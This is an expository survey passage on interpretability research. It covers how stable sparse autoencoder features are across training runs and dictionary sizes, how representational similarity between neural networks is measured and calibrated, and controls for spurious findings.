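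Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues then set some features to zero, put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in how often the two kinds fired. Removing the unstable features still harmed GPT-2's predictions and the reconstruction much less.

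The type of SAE made a large difference. In the table, JumpReLU is an SAE that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
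| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well. But a more stable SAE doesn't always reconstruct worse. JumpReLU with 93 active features explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had about a third as many unstable features.

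Poor training accounts for only part of the instability. As the researchers increased the TopK SAE's training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. We would expect this if some of the disagreements are ties, but it could also happen if the optimiser keeps getting stuck in the same sort of local optimum.

### Different information or different parts?

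If an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, its code determines the activations, and the activations determine the code that any other SAE would produce. Two perfect SAEs would therefore hold the same information even if they had no features in common. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations, and that what matters is whether it organises that geometry usefully. Imperfect SAEs can hold different information only about what their reconstructions miss, which was about 11% of the variance in the main GPT-2 experiment.

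So two lists of features that look different may contain largely the same information, divided differently, as with the two sets of vectors in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a decoder vector whether its feature was unstable. It worked about as well on SAEs from other seeds as on the SAE it was trained on, so unstable features tend to lie in the same region in every run. The main directions of the unstable vectors in one SAE also described the unstable vectors in other SAEs well.

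To show that a shared region can produce this result, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each example was a sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself. The spark condition explains why the 20 are harder to identify, since any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

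On GPT-2, however, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable features had an effective number of dimensions equal to 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace covering 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of an unrelated set of vectors, so some overlap between seeds is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way. Some may carry information that other runs missed.

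### Concepts that need more than one direction

Bhalla and colleagues suggest why activations would contain such regions. An SAE feature is a single direction that can be more or less active, but some concepts have several dimensions or loop back on themselves. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and colours lie on a curved surface. The model also uses this structure. When the researchers moved its activations smoothly from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the related outputs changed smoothly too.

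An SAE can represent a circle in two main ways. It can use a small group of features that together span the circle's plane, and recover the position from their relative strengths. Or it can tile the circle, with each feature responding to one part of it, such as Tuesday and its neighbours. We can rotate the vectors in the first case and shift the boundaries between tiles in the second, so different seeds can give different, equally valid decompositions.

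The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many partly redundant features covered each curved structure, and no small group of them was enough to reconstruct it. In the case of calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, while others indicated the decade. Increasing just one such feature may push the activations off the curve instead of along it, which would help explain why steering a model with single features often fails.

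If the meaning belongs to a group of features, researchers need a way to find the groups. Comparing decoder vectors isn't enough, because vectors that span a plane can be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to data on which features fire together. It estimates a coupling for each pair of features after accounting for how often each one fires and for the influence of all the others. A strong positive coupling suggests features that work together, and a strong negative one suggests tiles that exclude each other. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Still, the researchers describe this kind of grouping as a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of concepts, which makes the groups harder to detect.

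### How large should the dictionary be?

Agreement between seeds would not settle which features are right if the features changed with dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features to find out whether any size gives a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be split further).

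They first added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE, such as one that fired on the phrase "make sure", usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Features that closely resembled existing ones made the reconstruction worse, because it now included the same information twice. Replacing the existing features with these similar ones worked well, however. Larger SAEs therefore differ from smaller ones both in the information they hold and in how they divide it among features.

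The larger SAEs' features were not always simpler. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one could learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only the "blue square" feature. Since SAE training rewards few active features, it can favour the combinations even when colour and shape are unrelated.

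To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of an existing one. The meta-SAE approximated each vector as a sum of about four pieces from a set of 2,304. The pieces of the vector for "Einstein" included ones related to science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the pieces explained only 55% of the variance of the vectors, so many features were not simply sums of them, and nothing shows that the pieces themselves are atomic.

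### Choosing a dictionary by description length

If rewarding sparsity leads to unwanted combinations, we could minimise the number of bits instead. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a two-part code, in which a sender transmits the decoder once and then a list of active features for each token. If L₀ features are active out of F, and each activation takes B bits, the list takes at most about

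L₀(B + log₂ F) bits.

For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, about 65 active per token and seven bits per activation, this is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favours the SAE because its reconstruction isn't exact.

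The researchers compared SAEs that reconstructed MNIST's handwritten digits with the same error. Very sparse SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits, while dense ones learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

Minimizing description length can also discourage unnecessary combinations. Suppose features A and B are each active half the time, independently. Encoding them separately takes two bits in total. We could instead use three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both", which reduces the average number of active features from 1 to 0.75. But each of the three is active a quarter of the time and takes 0.81 bits, so the total rises to 2.43 bits. If A and B instead occur together 45% of the time and each occurs alone 5% of the time, the three features take about 1.57 bits,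 which is less than the two bits needed to encode A and B separately.

The result still depends on the code. In the example of colours and shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common. If we encode each feature separately, the six simple features take 5.5 bits and the nine combinations take 4.5, so the dictionary of combinations such as "blue square" gives the shorter code. If the code instead uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape, both dictionaries take log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and only the number of vectors in the decoder distinguishes them.

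The formula also doesn't help to choose between seeds, because it gives the same number of bits for any two TopK SAEs with the same k and the same number of features, whatever those features are. A finer code that used how often each feature fires might distinguish them, but not if their dictionaries are rotations of each other within a symmetrical region.

### Training for consistency

Song and colleagues argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about whether SAEs trained from different seeds can learn the same features, and that consistency should be a goal of training. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the average cosine similarity between the features of two SAEs after the best one-to-one matching. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63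 for standard SAEs. On activations from a language model, TopK SAEs with suitable settings reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80.

This contradicts earlier results less than it seems to. An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that two-thirds match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of 0.4. In the second case, a third of the features would fail the 0.7 test.

TopK's advantage on artificial data also didn't hold on GPT-2, where L1 SAEs were more stable. The artificial data suited TopK because the researchers set k to the true number of active features. But L1 training doesn't guarantee stability. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained L1 SAEs on small networks that solve physics equations. The average cosine between seeds was only 0.33 to 0.37, and just 1–2% of features exceeded 0.7. These SAEs typically used 77 to 141 features at once in a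 space of 128 dimensions. Two such codes can together use more than 128 features, which can't all be linearly independent, so the spark condition fails.

Others have tried to change the SAE itself. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. They prove that getting almost the same dictionary doesn't guarantee getting almost the same codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features, as in the example with a, b and c.

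Their remedy is based on the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse code z, where D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. The condition means that features active together must be nearly at right angles. If two codes gave the same reconstruction, their difference z would give Dz = 0, which the left-hand inequality rules out when δ is below 1 and z isn't zero. Checking every combination of features would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for combinations that arise when two observed codes are put together. They prove that if the observed codes are also varied enough, two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and that the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

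A concept on a circle can fall outside this theorem. Three vectors 120 degrees apart can represent the circle using only nonnegative activations, but they add up to zero, which violates the isometry condition. If the SAE allows negative activations, two perpendicular vectors are enough, but both are active almost all the time, and the theorem requires that no two features always occur together.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. AbsTopK keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so one vector can represent both a direction and its opposite. A penalty pushes the dictionary towards the isometry condition. A multi-step encoder corrects its code five times. In the table, "overlap" is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

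| SAE | Artificial data: cosine | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia 160M: error | Pythia 160M: cosine | Pythia 160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and multi-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

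On artificial data, all three changes together made the runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia, the SAE with all three changes had the lowest error, but its runs agreed less than those of plain TopK on both measures in the table. Its activation strengths did differ less between runs. Two TopK SAEs typically share about 23 of their 40 active features on a given input (an overlap of 0.398), while two SAEs with AbsTopK alone share about 31. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to optimisation, but their experiments don't rule out that Pythia's activations fail to meet the theorem's conditions.

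Another approach is to select features from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 vectors that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This method avoids a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but it requires training several SAEs first. The further training also made some of the selected features less stable, which suggests that directions specific to one run can help reconstruction.

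### Useful pieces or the model's own units?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Song and colleagues think that a unique set of features is still a reasonable goal, and that much of the inconsistency comes from poor choices of method.

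The GPT-2 results partly support Song and colleagues. More than half of a dictionary's features can reappear in nearly every run, and these features account for most of the dictionary's performance in reconstruction and prediction. They also depend on what GPT-2 has learned, since the share of recurring features drops sharply on an untrained network.

But a stable feature need not be one of the model's own units. If training favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it may do so with every seed, and all 96 runs would then learn the combination. Restricting the SAE can also make its features stable. An SAE with a fixed dictionary chosen by hand would have the same features in every run, but it might describe the model badly. Song and colleagues would find it harder to answer the objection that features change with dictionary size than the objection that they change with the seed, because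 better optimisation at one size gives no reason to prefer that size.

Differences between runs don't matter for many purposes. If a feature reliably detects legal citations in new text, people can use it to find them even if another run would have divided the concept differently. The differences matter much more when someone draws a conclusion from a feature's absence. According to Paulo and Belrose, some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. If a single SAE had no feature for deception, that would be weak evidence that the model has no such concept, because another seed or a larger dictionary might reveal one. Unstable features have little effect on average, but that isn't reassuring, because a feature that fires on one token in a million could matter a great deal on that token and hardly change the average.

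## Do networks that predict equally well learn the same representation?

Two sparse autoencoders can divide up a single network's activations differently. Comparing networks directly avoids this problem, but the networks may have different numbers of neurons, and even if they share an architecture, neuron 12 need not represent the same thing in both. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare the patterns in the resulting vectors.

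### Three ways to compare vectors

One approach is to look for a linear map between the two sets of vectors. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each network, whose values correlate best across the inputs, then the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. Model stitching also tests for a linear map. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a single trained linear layer and checks whether the combination still works. Neither method accounts for how strongly a network represents a feature, because a linear map can stretch any direction.

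Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares kernels. A network's kernel is a table that gives, for every pair of inputs, the inner product of their vectors. If the rows of X and Y are the two networks' vectors for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a network's vectors or scaling them equally leaves it unchanged, but stretching one direction does not. Directions with little variance hardly affect it.

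Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. It does not measure how far away those neighbours are or how the more distant inputs are arranged.

The table shows all three measures for the four kinds of record in the 20-column table, with each bit written as −1 or 1 and k = 2.

| Representations compared | CCA | CKA | mKNN |
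|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) and (B, A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (10A, B) and (A, 10B) | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| (A, B) and (A, A XOR B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two representations hold the same information, but no measure gives them a perfect score, because converting one into the other requires a nonlinear operation. If we replace A XOR B with a coin flip unrelated to the table, CCA and CKA still give 0.5. We therefore can't tell from a middling score whether two networks hold different information or divide the same information into different parts.

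Researchers disagree about which differences between representations a similarity measure should count. Some argue that it should ignore rotations but not stretching, because the relative strength of activations matters for a network's task. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* calls the best choice of measure an open question.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

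*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large networks learn to represent the reality that produces them.

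Their first experiment compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on a broad set of other visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of those that did badly varied more.

The second compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The researchers checked whether pictures with nearby representations in a vision model had captions with nearby representations in a language model. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, although they had learned only from text.

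Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network is more likely to be capable of expressing the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen as they grow, which would keep a large network from using its extra capacity to develop an elaborate representation of its own.

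They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. A contrastive learner tries to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time or were a random pair. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the inner product of their vectors approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

plus a constant. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If each appears in 1% of scenes and both appear in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, which gives about 5.6 bits. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one description. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so a vision model and a language model should end up with the same kernel. (A kernel fixes the vectors only up to a rotation or reflection,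 so even here the individual variables could differ.)

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and that no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They found that more detailed captions aligned better with the pictures. The highest alignment they report between vision and language models was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per input, the two models shared 1.6 on average. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

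### How random numbers come to look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks larger can raise their similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common.

Part of the problem is width, the number of dimensions in a vector. If two networks represent the same n inputs with unrelated vectors of d independent random numbers, their CKA is roughly d/(n + d) instead of zero. For 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 with 1,024 dimensions and about 0.89 with 8,192. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly all at right angles, so both kernels have similar large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. The effect is smaller in real networks, whose vectors vary mostly along a few directions, but it still grows with width.

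The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, so Huh and colleagues' 0.16 was well above chance. (For the four kinds of record above, with two neighbours each, it is 0.67, so an overlap of 0.5 was no sign of agreement.)

Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. This is the same error as searching millions of pairs of columns for a correlation and reporting the strongest one without accounting for how many pairs were searched.

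To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and recompute the score many times. They apply the same shuffle to every layer and repeat the search for the best match each time. If τ is roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

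They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each measure's score correlated with the language models' ranking by performance. Procrustes distance measures how well one set of vectors fits the other after a rotation.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
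| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so even the distances between neighbours did not match. They found the same pattern between language models and video models if the video models were large enough.

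The critique doesn't undermine Huh and colleagues' main experiments, which used mKNN, but it weakens their explanation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that if two networks converged on the same kernel, the distances between their vectors would also agree, which mKNN doesn't test. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is also no agreement about what the networks would be converging towards.

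### When one easy feature decides the score

Calibration removes similarity that arises by chance. It does not show which features are responsible for the rest.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a small network that learned to output two features of a binary string: an easy one that was a linear function of the input, and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network output both perfectly on new inputs, each through a linear readout from the same layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%.

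Since CKA effectively squares the variances, a tenfold difference becomes a hundredfold one. Suppose a network represents only these two features, with variances of 50 and 5. A second network that represents only the easy feature has a CKA of 0.995 with the first, even though the second can't do half of the task. A network that represents only the hard feature has a CKA of 0.10 with the first.

Lampinen and colleagues report the same problem with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the distances between inputs in one system with those in another. A network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Among networks trained on several features at once, those that had learned only hard features resembled each other less than they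 resembled networks that had learned easy features from the same inputs.

One reason for the bias is that networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported these experiments, found that a feature's frequency in the data and its position in the output sequence also affect how much of the representation it takes up.

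The other reason is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To compute A XOR B, one network might use a unit for "A or B" and another for "A and B", and subtract the second from the first. A different network might use "A but not B" and "B but not A", and add them. The first network's units can't distinguish A alone from B alone, and the second network's units can't distinguish A and B together from neither. So neither layer can be computed from the other, although both networks always give the right answer.

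These results make both high and low similarity scores hard to interpret. Two networks may score highly because they share a few easy features, or score poorly even though they have learned the same difficult task. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that shared easy features may help explain why very different AI architectures match brain recordings about equally well. Their main examples are small networks, but they cite similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

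### Equal loss, different clusters

Two models with the same output probabilities have linearly related representations under the diversity assumption. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee this, using classifiers that arrange the same clusters of inputs in different orders.

In each classifier, the vectors for one class form a cluster near that class's output vector. Some of the clusters, along with their output vectors, are swapped in the second classifier, so that classes which were neighbours no longer are. Making the output vectors longer pushes the probability of the most likely class towards 1 in both classifiers, however the clusters are arranged. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifiers' predictions fell from 0.89 at a length of 3 to 0.0001 at a length of 18, while the average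 canonical correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001.

The classifiers still assign different probabilities to unlikely classes. For a picture of a truck, one might give "ship" one in a million and "horse" one in a billion, while the other does the reverse. This hardly affects the divergence, but recovering the linear map requires the logarithms of those tiny probabilities. The paper therefore defines another distance between models, based on how differences in log-probability vary, and proves that models close by this measure must have similar representations. A language model's training loss doesn't guarantee this, because most words are very unlikely at any given point in a text.

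The researchers found a similar result with image classifiers trained with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. The runs had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, their predictions also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, despite the similar losses. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which gives some support to Huh and colleagues' claim about capacity.

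*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines supervised training procedures that can produce many models with equally good results on ordinary test data. These models may behave differently under stress, for example when people use them in conditions that differ from those of the test. Test data from the same source as the training data can't show which model is better in those conditions.

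### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by gravity, which also explains much else. A network trained only to predict orbits could succeed by learning the ellipse, gravity, or something else.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in planets' positions in new solar systems. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that already represented the quantities in Newton's law should learn to do this from few examples, but this network's force predictions were poor.

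The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. With a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found the correct law every time. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the strange formulas are better evidence that the network's predictions followed no single simple law than that the network had computed a cosine of a cosine.

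Vafa and colleagues found a more understandable failure in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers trained them further to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. The networks seemed to have kept little information about the board beyond what they needed for the original task.

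Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit result to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector. The vectors for neighbouring bins therefore started out unrelated, and even after training, a linear probe could explain only about 86% of the variance in the coordinates. A network that represents positions badly will have difficulty computing distances, and therefore the forces that depend on them.

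Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how much of the variance in each quantity a linear probe could explain.

| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

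So the same architecture can learn something like Newton's account or something like Kepler's. The network with 100 positions made better long-range predictions, so the two weren't exactly equal in accuracy, and anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one further from Newton's account.

The networks may differ mainly in how they organise the information they hold. The simulated sun was always equally strong, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, and two exact positions a known time apart are generally enough to work out the ellipse. Both networks therefore received enough information to compute both the force and the ellipse. Liu and colleagues argue that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation.

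### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the orbit experiments, networks with different representations also made slightly different predictions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compared networks whose outputs were effectively identical for every possible input.

Each network draws a single picture. It takes the position of a pixel as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network draws a skull and was bred on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures would have offspring. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by ordinary gradient descent.

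They could also draw a picture of how each hidden neuron responded to every pixel. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of these pictures matched from the early layers onwards, and some neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, most of the pictures were irregular patches, and the symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while in the trained network it distorted the output image without any recognisable pattern.

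Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles the two halves of the skull separately instead of reusing one description, and entangled, because changes that should be independent affect each other. The training loss didn't favour reuse, because the network was trained on every pixel and reusing half of the skull wouldn't have made any pixel more accurate. A two-part code could have favoured the symmetric network, which has to describe the shared shape only once.

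Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the order is still there and they simply looked along the wrong directions, as with the rotated factors of a Gaussian model. The difference between the two networks remained when they looked at principal components instead of single neurons, and when they changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time.

It is harder to know how far the result applies to larger systems. The researchers call their setting a toy domain. A network that draws one picture never has to handle anything new, but a language model has to handle so many situations that reusing rules may be the only way to do it. Their evidence from language models comes from GPT-3, released in 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong each time. They acknowledge that such failures become harder to find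 as models grow, but argue that the underlying fractures could still be there, since the network that drew a perfect skull had them too. That is a fair warning, but it also means that good behaviour alone could never count against their hypothesis.

### What agreement is evidence of

Agreement between different networks is stronger evidence that they have found something real when they could easily have disagreed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dataset contains an artefact that every network trained on it will learn. Ten such networks will agree whether or not the artefact is there, so after seeing them agree we should still put the chance at 20%.

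Models that share an architecture can have similar representations before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Width may account for some of the similarity before training, but the comparison shows that a high score between trained models need not come from anything they have learned about the world.

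Networks can also learn similar representations because they share an objective. In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, contrastive learners converge on how often things occur together, including any pairings introduced by whoever collected the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins are both trained to match crops, and both responded to the people in the fish photographs. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make AI systems resemble people, and that designs suited to the available hardware tend to succeed. Either tendency could make networks more alike without making them more accurate.

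Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence, because the two have different inputs and usually different objectives. But their data are not independent. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and a caption usually describes what its author could see in the picture. If a photo agency puts its name on its pictures and in their captions, both models can learn to group their inputs by agency.

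The inputs used for the comparison also affect the score, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* emphasises. Suppose every fish in a set of test pictures has an angler holding it, and no other picture contains a person. A network that responds to fish and one that responds to people would agree perfectly on those pictures. Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. If both fish and anglers trigger a state, something has to determine whether it represents fish, anglers, or "fish or angler". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't determine this, and that proponents of the Platonic hypothesis therefore risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

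## How can a spurious representation be told from a sound one?

A representation can be spurious even if it gives a short description of the data or different models agree on it. Researchers can use several other checks, and an invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose a researcher pools 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 each from two hospitals, North and South, in files that don't record the hospital. North treats more severe cases, and radiologists see pneumonia in 800 of its scans but only 200 of South's. A clustering algorithm sorts the scans into two groups of 1,000. A radiologist reads a sample from each group and finds pneumonia in 80% of the first sample and 20% of the second, so the algorithm seems to have sorted the scans by disease.

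Two explanations fit these figures. The disease hypothesis is that the groups follow cloudy patches in the lungs, which appear in 80% of the scans with pneumonia and 20% of the others. The hospital hypothesis is that the groups follow the brightness and borders that each hospital's equipment gives its images. In that case, the first group consists of North's scans, 80% of which happen to show pneumonia.

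### Running the method again

A second run with a new seed will probably produce the same two groups whether they reflect the disease or the hospital's equipment. If the equipment affects more pixels than the disease does, the hospital grouping may even reappear more consistently. Retraining can, however, reveal when the scans form one featureless cloud that the algorithm cut at an arbitrary place. Two unrelated even splits of 2,000 scans agree on about 51% of them under the most favourable matching of groups. Agreement far above 51% between runs shows that the split isn't an accident of the seed.

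Retraining with a new random seed is a useful check for sparse autoencoders, where many features from one run have no counterpart in the next. But a feature that returns every time may still be an artefact. PCA has no random start, so it produces the same phantom waves in every run on the same recordings. Chance patterns also recur, because a new seed doesn't change the sample. In the table of 20 patients and 5,000 columns of coin flips, the same 12 pairs of columns would match in every run.

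*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends varying the data, the checkpoints and the analysis choices as well as the seed. It cites a neuroscience study in which research groups used the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. Resampling the data helps when a pattern depends on a few unusual records. It would not separate the matching columns, though, because they agree for all 20 patients and only new patients could show the difference.

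### Dead salmons and random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of comparisons, and reported that some of them predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

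The paper proposes a control for this. We run the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights, count how many score at least as well as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

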